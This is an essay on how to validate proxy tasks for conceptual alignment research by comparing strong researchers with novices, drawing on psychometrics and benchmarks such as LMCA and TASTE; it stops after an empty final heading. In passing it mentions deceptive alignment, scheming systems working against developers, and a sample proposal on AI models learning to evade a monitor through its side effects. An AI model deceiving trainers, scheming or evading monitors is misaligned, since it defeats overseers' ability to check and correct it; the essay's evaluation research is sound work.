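# Testing proxies for conceptual alignment research on strong and novice human researchers

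## What a conceptual alignment proxy is and what the known-groups test asks

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of the work is experimental, where researchers train a model, change something and measure what happens. Some of it is mathematical. Conceptual alignment research is the part that advances mainly by argument, because neither an experiment nor a formal proof can settle the question by the time somebody needs an answer. Its questions include whether a training method that works on current models would still work on one able to deceive its trainers, and which threats deserve attention.

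A developer who wants an AI system to help with conceptual alignment research needs to know whether the system's judgement on conceptual questions is good. Nobody can mark the answers to these questions, so evaluators use a proxy task (a proxy, for short), which is a task they can score that stands in for an ability they cannot score directly. For example, they might have the system rate arguments and compare its ratings with those of a few experts, or have it choose the more promising of two research proposals.

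A high score on a proxy is of little use unless it reflects the ability the proxy is meant to measure. One way to check this is a known-groups test, in which novices and researchers whom the field regards as strong all take the proxy, and the investigator looks at whether the strong researchers score higher. With a separate measure of each person's contribution to the field, the investigator can also estimate how much of the variation in contribution the score explains. No published study appears to have carried out this whole procedure on a conceptual alignment proxy, and the closest evidence covers only parts of it.

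### Research that only argument can evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, a single number is enough. For example, an AI developer can see whether a model's error in predicting text has gone down. Biology and physics, which he calls normal science, need looser judgements about whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but further experiments and mathematics constrain those judgements. Experiments and mathematics constrain conceptual research only weakly, so people evaluate it mostly by thinking and arguing until they come to a view. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Within alignment, he includes Nick Bostrom's early case for taking the problem seriously, attempts to define agency formally,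 and the first proposals for supervising AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge.

The definition depends on how research is evaluated, not on the kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its predictions and mathematics. The same mental skills may still serve a theoretical physicist and a conceptual alignment researcher equally well, so a task that identifies good conceptual researchers may simply be identifying good reasoners in general.

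What counts as conceptual work also changes over time. Researchers could once only argue about deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training for strategic reasons, but they can now test some hypotheses about it experimentally. Carlsmith counts work as conceptual to the extent that no such test is available when someone has to judge it.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, with disagreements that persist far longer than in the experimental sciences. But he adds that, in philosophy at least, people agree a reasonable amount about which work is of top quality, even where they agree little about which answers are right. A known-groups test requires some agreement about who is good at working on the large questions, though not about the answers. Carlsmith regards the remaining disagreement, even about quality, as a reason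 for pessimism.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws a related distinction. It follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to mark. Almost anybody can mark whether a bus has been correctly recognised in a photograph, though it is hard to write down exactly what makes the answer right. Most conceptual alignment research is both fuzzy and hard to mark, because in the view of Bowkis and colleagues, human judgement of the output is systematically flawed.

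### Why deference raises the stakes

As long as people review everything an AI system writes, a bad argument from the system wastes some of their time, but it can do more harm once they stop reviewing. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines deferring as letting AI systems do virtually all of the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people would also no longer be able to contain a system that turned out to be badly misaligned.

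The essay mostly sets aside the possibility that the systems are scheming, or deliberately working against their developers. Deference could still fail because the systems are incompetent at work nobody can check. Redwood Research considers it reasonable to aim for judgement competitive with that of top human experts in safety research. Nobody knows exactly what level would be enough, partly because the plan relies on bootstrapping, in which the first systems improve the alignment and wisdom of the next ones, which do the same in turn. This could make up for modest shortcomings at the start, but not for every shortcoming, because deciding how to improve a successor safely is itself a conceptual problem, and a system that can't do conceptual work is poorly placed to solve it.

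People could instead keep the tasks at which AI systems are weak and hand over the rest. To do that, they need to know before the handover which tasks those are.

Redwood Research describes several ways to test how well an AI system does conceptual alignment research. Evaluators could study its performance in a neighbouring field that people can judge better, such as string theory, after removing the relevant results from its training data. They could also give it real work on a trial basis, or see whether it can reproduce or improve on unpublished conceptual research by organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All of these methods are slow, and checking a messy conceptual project that would take people several years may itself take many months or years.

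According to Redwood Research, a cheap, exam-style proxy may track a capability closely enough to show whether a change to a system has improved that capability, but it probably will not show how high the capability is in absolute terms. The essay compares such proxies to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have long used to compare language models. Nobody can tell from an MMLU score how good a chatbot will be. To establish that a system has passed some threshold, such as being fit to defer to, evaluators would at some point need a better and more expensive test. Developers who keep adjusting a system to raise its proxy score also risk raising the score without improving the capability.

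Human results could supply part of the missing scale. If novices average 60 on a proxy and strong researchers average 80, those averages give at least some reference for interpreting a system's score of 75. The comparison holds only if the proxy measures the same thing in AI systems as in people, which is a separate and serious problem.

There is a more basic reason to turn to people. A proxy score is evidence about the real task only if performance on the two is correlated, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this correlation directly when they cannot evaluate performance on the real task. They are writing about proxies for training AI systems, but the same problem applies to proxies used for measurement. They think researchers could solve it by understanding how AI systems generalise well enough to predict it, or by getting better at evaluating the real task. In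 the meantime, they propose practising on tasks with known answers, such as questions that experts in a field can judge and outsiders cannot, or research problems solved after a model's training data ended.

Human researchers offer another way to check a proxy. They have track records that include papers, ideas that others took up, and the opinions of colleagues who have argued with them for years. These records are patchy and biased, but they don't come from the proxy itself. AI systems have little comparable record in conceptual alignment.

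### Validating a test when there is no criterion

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1950s, when they wanted to know whether their tests measured qualities such as anxiety or rigidity. Most later work on the subject starts from the reasoning in Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For a conceptual alignment proxy, the construct is skill at conceptual alignment research. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. Investigators have to look for such evidence whenever no available measure is fully adequate to define the quality they are testing.

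Their paper gives an example of an inadequate standard. An investigator wants to know whether a feature of people's responses to a drawing test indicates compulsive rigidity, and uses psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity as the standard. One psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That rating is no better founded than the test. A senior researcher's opinion of a junior colleague can rest on equally thin observation, so a disagreement between that opinion and a proxy score would not by itself show which was wrong.

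No single comparison can settle the question, so investigators collect several kinds of evidence. The table lists the main kinds and the form each would take here.

| Kind of evidence | What the investigator does | For a conceptual alignment proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Samples test items systematically from a defined range of tasks | Requires an agreed account of what the research consists of |
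| Concurrent | Correlates the score with a criterion measured at about the same time | Compare scores with researchers' existing contributions |
| Predictive | Correlates the score with a criterion measured later | Test researchers now and assess their work in some years' time |
| Convergent and discriminant | Checks that the score correlates with measures of similar qualities and not with measures of different ones | Compare scores with another argument-rating task, and with a test of the field's vocabulary |
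| Known groups | Compares groups already believed to differ on the construct | Compare strong researchers with novices |

Cronbach and Meehl describe the last of these under the heading of group differences. Their example is a scale that Thurstone and Chave devised to measure attitudes towards the church. Church members and people who did not attend church scored differently on it. People go to church for many reasons, so the scale was not meant to measure attendance, but if the two groups had scored the same, there would have been serious reason to doubt that it measured attitudes towards the church.

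If strong researchers do no better than novices on a proxy, there is serious reason to doubt it, provided the study was large enough to detect a difference and the groups were chosen sensibly. Higher scores among strong researchers are only weak evidence for the proxy, because these researchers also tend to be older than novices, to have read more of the literature and to know how people in the field phrase things, and any of these could raise a score.

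Cronbach and Meehl warn that scores should match group membership only roughly. They remark that an intelligence test item correlating at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would be measuring little besides age. Some novices have good judgement and some established researchers have less than their reputation suggests, so the two groups' scores should overlap on a sound proxy. If every strong researcher outscored every novice, the task would probably be measuring membership of the field rather than good judgement.

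The other kinds of evidence help distinguish between such explanations. In a second example from the paper, a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness favours anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against ambition. Similarly, giving a vocabulary test alongside a conceptual alignment proxy would help show whether the proxy measures vocabulary rather than research skill.

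Cronbach and Meehl use the history of the thermometer to argue that validating a test against impressionistic judgements such as reputation need not be circular, even when the test is meant to improve on them. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. It then proved more regular than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for different samples of the same material, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. By then nobody used touch to check a thermometer. A conceptual alignment proxy could in principle become more trusted than reputation in the same way, but people came to trust the thermometer because of regularities that anyone could observe, and it is not clear what the equivalent would be in a field defined by a shortage of such regularities.

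### Whether the groups differ, and how much the score explains

The known-groups comparison can show that strong researchers outscore novices, but not the stronger claim that people with higher scores contribute more. The two claims are easy to confuse, and a made-up example with simple numbers shows how they differ.

Suppose 20 strong researchers and 20 novices take a proxy. The strong researchers average 80 points and the novices 60, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Dividing the gap between the means by this standard deviation gives a standardised difference (d) of 2, which is very large by the usual standards of psychology. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve, the probability that a randomly chosen strong researcher outscores a randomly chosen novice is about 0.92. This probability is called the AUC, and a value of 0.5 would mean no separation between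 the groups.

Now give each person a contribution score, meaning a measure, obtained independently of the proxy, of how much he or she has added to conceptual alignment research. Every novice gets 0. Suppose also that inside each group the proxy score is unrelated to contribution. The share of the variance in contribution that the proxy explains is the squared correlation:

r² = (covariance of the two scores)² ÷ (variance of proxy scores × variance of contribution scores)

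The variance of the proxy scores over all 40 people is 200, half of it within the groups and half between them. If every strong researcher has a contribution score of 1, the covariance is 5 and the variance of contribution is 0.25. Then r² is 25 ÷ 50, so the proxy explains half of the variance in contribution.

Suppose instead that the proxy scores stay the same, but 18 of the strong researchers have a contribution score of 1 and the other two, who founded lines of work that everybody else now follows, have 50. The covariance is then 29.5 and the variance of contribution is about 117, so r² is about 0.04.

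| | Contributions equal | Contributions concentrated in two people |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised difference (d) | 2 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Variance in contribution explained, all 40 people | 50% | 4% |
| Variance explained among the strong researchers alone | No variance to explain | 0% |

In the right-hand column, the proxy separates the groups as well as before but is almost unrelated to who contributes most. A test of familiarity with the literature could produce this result, since everyone who works seriously in the field has read the main papers but only a few people have changed its direction. The 4% also depends on the scale. It rises back to about 48% if the investigator ranks the 40 people by contribution instead of using raw scores, because ranking shrinks the distance between the two founders and everyone else.

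To screen out AI systems whose conceptual judgement is no better than a beginner's, a developer needs a proxy that separates strong researchers from novices, and the known-groups comparison tests this directly. To choose between two systems that both score well above novices, or to decide whether one of them matches the best human researchers, the developer needs a proxy that also distinguishes levels of judgement among strong researchers. A large d between strong researchers and novices does not guarantee that the proxy can do this.

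### What benchmark builders report at present

AI researchers mostly measure language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how far benchmark builders show that their benchmarks measure what the builders claim. They searched the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts coded the 445 benchmark papers that met the review's criteria.

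Some evidence of construct validity was present in 53.4% of the papers, but the standard was low and included papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About 144 papers (32.4%) included a human baseline, and 35.2% made a comparison with other benchmarks for similar abilities. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, which they say is common among alignment benchmarks.

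These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had moderate agreement, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Practice may also have changed since 2024.

The 32.4% is the figure closest to a known-groups test, but it makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because a human baseline can be a single average for everyone who took the test. Such an average doesn't show whether the better researchers scored higher than the rest.

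## Choosing a proxy: what existing tasks have recorded about human researchers

Two tasks, LMCA and TASTE, have records of how experienced people judged the items and how often they agreed with each other. An investigator can use these records to roughly estimate how high a strong researcher could score, how long a test would take and how much to trust its answer key.

### LMCA: rating critiques of an argument

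In LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the test-taker reads an argumentative text, called the position, and a critique of it, then rates how good the critique is. LMCA is the closest existing task to a conceptual alignment proxy, although AI safety is only one of its topics, alongside decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people who cannot agree whether a moral theory is true can often agree whether an objection to it is good.

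One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise is only about what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise is itself a moral claim when some of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are about what people ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. The two critiques begin with almost the same words, so a test-taker has to follow the logic to tell them apart.

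Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument |
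| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from strength multiplied by centrality |

If a critique completely refutes claims that carry half of the position, its strength is 1, its centrality is 0.5 and their product is 0.5. Raters often split the credit between strength and centrality differently, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

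Some of the rating rules are hard to guess. For example, when a position is ambiguous, the rater goes mainly by the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. Test-takers who don't know this rule will lose marks however well they reason. Strong researchers and novices would therefore need equal practice with the rubric before their scores could be meaningfully compared.

The 2025 dataset has 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld, the next most frequent rater, rated 211. The answer key is therefore mostly one person's judgement, with a partial check by five others.

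To find out how closely expert raters agree, Cooper and colleagues had six people rate critiques from a set of 52, which covered 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth 23. They first worked without seeing one another's ratings. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only for a reason to do with the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed.

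The measure of disagreement is a loss, where 0 means identical ratings. Half of the loss is usually the difference between the two overall ratings. The other half is a weighted average of the differences on the remaining scores, with the most weight on the product of strength and centrality. Cooper and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone's final ratings, and the table gives the range of losses across raters.

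| | The critiques everyone rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| After discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

The figures after discussion probably overstate how reproducible the key is, because each person's own final ratings are part of the average and the raters had by then spent a working day trying to persuade each other. A researcher who takes the test alone is in the same position as the raters before discussion.

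Much of the initial disagreement seems to have come from haste. Before seeing the other raters' ratings, Cooper rechecked most of her own, with ratings from AI models available for comparison. Her loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077, and the raters' impression was that the AI ratings contributed little to the drop. Test-takers should therefore have time to reread their answers, or the test will partly measure how careful they are.

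A larger comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5, the best AI model in the paper, had a loss of 0.208. There is no figure for a human novice, so nobody knows whether a novice would do worse than GPT-5 or about as well as Oesterheld.

The scoring rule also matters. The average overall rating in the dataset is just over 0.3. A novice who expects most critiques to be decent and rates them around 0.6 loses marks on nearly every item, even if they put the critiques in the right order. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a ranking loss, which depends only on how someone orders critiques of the same position. The experts' initial ratings had ranking losses of 0.007 to 0.024 on the 52 critiques, while random ratings had a loss of 0.173 on the larger dataset. The experts' losses are so close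 to zero that the measure leaves little room to distinguish an outstanding researcher from a competent one, although the set is small and these figures are very uncertain.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and larger release of LMCA, with 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. (The similar figure in the earlier paper, 1,458, is a number of ratings.) Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that the score is now the correlation between a test-taker's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. How generous a rater tends to be doesn't affect a correlation, so novices are no longer at a disadvantage for expecting better critiques.

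The estimated ceiling on this scale is about 85, because the expert ratings that form the key are noisy. If that noise is the only thing that stops a perfect judge from scoring 100, the key's reliability is about 0.72 (0.85 squared), so about 28% of the variance in the ratings is noise. Because the ceiling is for a perfect judge, a strong researcher who had no part in writing the key would probably score below 85, by an unknown amount.

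### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

Choosing what to work on is closer to a researcher's job than rating critiques is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill by showing two AI safety research proposals and asking which one experienced researchers preferred.

The proposals in TASTE are for empirical research, so it is not a conceptual alignment proxy as it stands. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, starting from human proposals for four-month projects in a fellowship run by Anthropic, the model's developer. A typical proposal would measure whether an AI system gets better at evading a monitor when it can observe the monitor's side effects, such as delays. An experiment can answer that question, but researchers must first decide whether the result would matter, and they mostly settle that by argument. TASTE therefore covers some conceptual judgement, mixed with judgement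 about which experiments will work.

The key comes from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Baig and colleagues recruited them from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. Four of the ten judged each set of three proposals written for the same research question. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for an idea worthy of a full-time researcher, and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

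The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, across all confidence levels, these researchers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements held with strong confidence after discussion. That figure comes from 58 comparisons, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, even if the comparisons are independent. The rise from 59% to 68% among confident judgements could easily be due to chance.

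Baig and colleagues built the final benchmark from preferences that one researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, keeping only pairs of proposals where that researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They included pairs whose proposals were written for different questions, since the scores put all proposals on one scale. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92.

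Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the key on 77% of these pairs, but nobody took the 92-pair test. For many of the pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so they simulated one. For example, the researcher who set the answer might have given proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. The simulation draws a score for A from one of the two people in the other discussion pair for A's question, and does the same for B. If it draws a 3 for A and a 2 for B, A is again higher, which counts as agreement. Ties are excluded, which leaves 85 pairs. They think the estimate is slightly too low because the simulated researcher is often a composite of two people, who may use the scale differently.

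Other choices about which pairs to include raise or lower the agreement figure. When Baig and colleagues use only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, agreement is 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify. When they enforce the ten-appearance limit by removing surplus pairs at random, agreement ranges from 70% to 82%. Excluding the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs, with agreement of about 70%. They also tested how their filters affected agreement on the same data, so agreement might be slightly lower on new pairs chosen by the same rules. These results suggest that an experienced researcher from this community would match the key between 70% and 83% of the time.

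The key also depends mostly on three of the ten researchers, who supplied 79 of the 92 answers. One of those three supplied 38, and four of the ten supplied none.

### DTBench, ACCoRD and TastyBench

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Redwood Research and Anthropic's combined score for AI models. DTBench and ACCoRD make up 20% each. Cooper and colleagues report no human test-takers for either in their announcement.

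DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. They concern situations where something can predict an AI model's behaviour or the model deals with near copies of itself. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked them all. Expert opinion matters less because the questions have correct answers. But people who have studied decision theory would have a large advantage, whatever their skill at alignment research. Human participants would also have to imagine having copies of themselves.

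ACCoRD needs no answer key because it checks whether a test-taker's answers are consistent, for instance whether the probability given for A is at least as high as the probability given for A and B together. It has close to 14,000 such checks, of which its builders reviewed and approved 567 for the index. An AI model can answer each question in a fresh conversation, whereas a person remembers earlier questions and can adjust later answers to fit. Consistency is also a low standard, since someone with consistent but mistaken beliefs would get full marks.

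TastyBench belongs to a family of tasks that Baig and colleagues describe as measuring research taste by how many citations papers receive and how fast. Its answers come from citations after publication rather than from a panel of raters.

### No scores by experience

Neither the LMCA paper nor the announcement of the index breaks the ratings down by the raters' experience or mentions a novice group. TASTE's appendices give results for each researcher, labelled R0 to R9, but do not identify which had six months' experience and which had four years'.

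In TASTE, the ten researchers' individual agreement with their peers before discussion ranged from 45% to 61%, based on 12 to 53 pairs each. With so few pairs, chance alone would produce a spread about that wide. The results are therefore no evidence that some of the ten were better at the task than others, but there were too few pairs to detect even moderately large differences.

Baig and colleagues share their underlying human data with AI safety researchers on request. Anyone who could match the ten labels to years of experience could run a first, very rough comparison. But all ten researchers counted as experienced when they joined, so the comparison would be between junior and less junior researchers, with no true novices.

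### When strong researchers write the answer key

If strong researchers outscore novices on LMCA, they may be better judges of arguments. They may also have read the same books as the people who wrote the key and come to share their views on which objections are interesting and which problems matter. Either would raise a score that measures agreement with the key, so the score cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

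A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A proxy has 100 two-choice items, and researchers from school of thought A wrote the answer key. On 60 of the items, the better answer is clear to anyone who reasons well. The answers to the other 40 depend on outlook, and a rival school, B, would give the opposite ones. Novices get 75% of the first 60 items right and guess on the other 40, so they score 45 + 20 = 65. The strong researchers all come from school A. They do no better than novices on the first 60 items, but they give school A's answer on 80% of the other 40, so they score 45 + 32 = 77.

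| | Score on school A's key | Score on school B's key | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Strong researchers with no better judgement | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| Strong researchers with better judgement (85% right on the 60 items) | 83 | 59 | 71 |

Researchers with no better judgement than novices outscore them by 12 points on school A's key and trail them by 12 on school B's. If better judgement adds six points to the researchers' scores, they lead by 18 on school A's key and trail by six on school B's. Averaging the scores from the two keys gives the real difference, which is zero in the first case and six points in the second. An investigator who has only school A's key sees a gap of 12 or 18 points and cannot tell how much of it is due to skill.

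Some evidence suggests that LMCA's critique format limits the problem. Cooper and colleagues report that, after discussion, raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. Large disagreements remained on three of the 52 critiques. One was about interpretation, one about how much of the critique the position had already taken into account, and one about how convincing an appeal to intuition was. Cooper and colleagues note that people's intuitions about such examples tend to match the conclusions they already hold, and that different raters might have produced different results.

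All of this agreement is among people who chose to work on the project together, so it is weak evidence of whether an equally able outsider would agree. The same people also wrote some of the critiques, and according to the paper, their long ones are almost always strong. Raters did not see who had written a critique, but could often tell. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. A strong researcher who knew this group's work might recognise its style, which would give them an advantage over a novice.

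### Three remedies and what they cost

The remedy that takes the least work is to have a separate group write the answer key. For the philosophical items in LMCA, academic philosophers with no ties to AI safety could do it. If strong alignment researchers matched the philosophers' ratings better than novices did, a shared alignment outlook would be an unlikely explanation. Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so at 10 minutes each, 52 of them would take one person about nine hours, or four people a combined 35 hours or so before any discussion. TASTE's key took a combined 90 hours for 45 research questions, with four researchers spending two and a half hours on every five questions, including discussion.

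An independent group costs money, but the bigger problem is that people far enough from alignment research to be independent may know too little about it to judge its arguments. If philosophers rate an objection to a training method as weak because they do not know how training works, strong researchers who rate the objection correctly will score lower. This remedy therefore works best for items that need little technical background, which are also the items least like alignment research.

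An investigator can avoid panels by using items whose outcome is now known. A test-taker might choose between two proposals that researchers have since carried out, or judge an old argument about how AI systems would behave that somebody later tested. Some such arguments exist because experiments have since addressed some conceptual questions, as Carlsmith observes of deceptive alignment. However, there are few of them, and strong researchers tend to know the outcomes already, so they would answer from memory while novices have to use judgment. Unpublished outcomes avoid this problem, but the investigator has to obtain them or wait for them. Questions that an experiment eventually settled also may not be representative of questions that no experiment can settle.

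Citations look like outcomes and are easier to obtain, but using them brings back the circularity. The people who cite conceptual alignment papers belong to the same community that wrote the key and trained the strong researchers. A researcher who can predict citations may therefore know more about what is fashionable in the field than about what is true.

The most informative remedy is to collect several answer keys from people in different schools of thought and score every test-taker on each. If strong researchers outscore novices on every key, including those from schools they don't belong to, a shared outlook would not explain their advantage well. The proxy is measuring which school they belong to if they score higher only on their own school's key. With two keys and three raters per key, 52 LMCA items would take about 52 hours of rating, not counting discussion.

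Each additional key adds expense, and because the field is small, every expert who helps write one leaves fewer people to take the test. Someone also has to decide what the schools are and who belongs to each, and any answer will draw objections. Even several keys cannot expose a mistake that all the schools share. For a first study, two keys on about 50 items still seem the best use of a limited budget, because a single key leaves the main objection unanswered and there are too few outcome-based items to make up a whole test.

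### What filtering for agreement removes

Baig and colleagues made TASTE's key more reliable largely by discarding items. Proposals written for the same question yielded 285 comparisons after discussion in which neither side gave a tie. Keeping only the judgements with strong confidence left 58, and requiring a two-point difference in score left 18. Agreement on those 18 was 83%.

The filters removed some noise, but filtering for confidence and wide score gaps does not distinguish misreadings from differences in judgement. Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6%, both found the text confusing. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of how important, feasible or original the project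 was. Good researchers are supposed to be better than other people at these last two kinds of judgement.

Items on which everyone agrees are often easy, and novices get easy items right as well. Contested items may separate the groups better, but their keys are less reliable. Some arithmetic shows the trade-off. Let k be the probability that the key is right on a two-choice item, and let s and n be the probabilities that a strong researcher and a novice choose the right answer. If the key's mistakes are unrelated to the test-takers' mistakes, a strong researcher matches the key with probability ks + (1 − k)(1 − s). The corresponding expression for a novice has n in place of s, and subtracting one from the other gives:

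difference in agreement with the key = (2k − 1) × (s − n)

A key that is right 60% of the time therefore shows only a fifth of the true difference. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Items | Key right | Strong researchers right | Novices right | True difference | Difference the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 95% | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points |
| Contested | 60% | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 5 points |
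| Contested, with a better key | 80% | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 15 points |

Filtering doesn't help in this example, because the agreed items show about the same small difference as the contested ones. Improving the key on contested items triples the difference. If strong researchers tend to share the key's mistakes, the formula no longer holds and contested items will exaggerate the difference. A better key therefore has to come from more varied people, not just more people.

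LMCA's history suggests that rereading can improve a key without losing hard items. Cooper reduced her own loss by more than a third by rereading, and she kept every critique. Cooper and colleagues also deliberately added difficult items, choosing AI-written critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed. Raters could correct disagreements caused by misreading and record the real ones, so that an investigator can score contested items separately.

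Some of TASTE's 92 pairs are still contested. The researchers in the other discussion pair disagreed with the key on 16 of them and were evenly split on 6. If strong researchers also reject the key's answers on those 16, and do so more often than novices, the key is probably wrong there, and a high score on them is a bad sign.

### A checklist for choosing a proxy

None of the existing tasks can be used unchanged. LMCA's AI safety and philosophy items are the best starting point, because they test argument directly and their key has been inspected most closely. Before choosing any proxy, an investigator should check the following.

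- Most items turn on argument. If a quick experiment or a textbook could settle an item, leave it out or score it separately.
- Nobody who wrote the key, or discussed the items with someone who did, takes the test.
- At least two groups with different outlooks have written keys, and no one person supplied most of the answers in either.
- The key's reliability is known from ratings that people made independently, before any discussion.
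- Contested items are still in the test, with a record of how the experts split, and the investigator has removed only those that people misread or could not understand.
- Writing style does not reveal the answers. LMCA's weak critiques are mostly the work of AI models, and experienced readers may recognise the style. The experiments in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used paraphrased critiques to check whether an AI judge relied on wording, and the same check would work on people.
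- Knowledge of the literature earns few marks. TASTE's instructions tell researchers to penalise proposals that repeat published work, which a novice cannot detect. A short summary of earlier work beside each proposal would help.
- Both groups practise on the rubric with items that do not count, and have time to reread their answers.
- The scoring rule ignores general generosity and leaves room above the average strong researcher. A pilot with two or three experts will show whether they already score close to the maximum.
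- The test fits into the time that busy people will give. At the original raters' pace, TASTE's 50 proposals would take about 5 hours, and 52 short LMCA critiques between 4 and 13.

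## Choosing and recruiting the strong researchers and the novices

The investigator needs a rule for deciding who counts as a strong researcher and who counts as a novice. The rule can't use the proxy score, because the groups would then differ on the proxy by construction. Beck (2020), in *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, reviewed 72 reports on test development and found that the choice of experts often seemed somewhat arbitrary. Those experts mostly reviewed test items. An arbitrary choice does more damage in a known-groups study, because the groups are the standard for judging the proxy.

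### Rules for calling someone strong

| Rule | What it captures | What else it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Peer nomination | Skill that colleagues have seen in drafts, reviews and conversation | Being well known, arguing confidently, agreeing with the nominators |
| Seniority | Years of practice | Age, joining the field early, management ability |
| Citations | Work that other researchers used | Experiments, datasets and surveys, large teams, publishing in formal venues |
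| Forum votes and retrospective reviews | Arguments that many readers valued | Lively writing, an existing following, conclusions that readers like |
| Selection by a fellowship or employer | Performance in applications, interviews and work trials | Programming ability, credentials, fit with the organisation's agenda, freedom to relocate |

Seniority is the easiest criterion to apply when choosing strong researchers, and probably the worst. The field is young, and someone who has worked in it for ten years may have spent most of that time running experiments or managing people. Citations are also an unreliable measure, because a researcher who releases a useful dataset can get more of them than one who shows that a whole research agenda rests on a mistake. Much conceptual work also appears in forum posts, which citation databases cover poorly.

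Forum votes do cover those posts. Members of LessWrong, a forum where a lot of conceptual alignment work appears, also hold a yearly review in which they vote on posts that are at least a year old. The delay reduces the advantage of novelty, but the voters still come from one community and know who wrote each post.

Fellowships and employers learn more about a person than a voter does, especially if they run work trials, but they select for a mixture of skills. Baig and colleagues recruited through a fellowship and a research centre for TASTE. That makes sense for judging proposals for experiments, but here it would let in many good experimenters with no particular talent for conceptual work.

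Nomination is the best starting point because it is the only method that lets the investigator ask about conceptual skill directly. Its value depends on whether the nominators can recognise that skill.

### Whether reputation tracks skill

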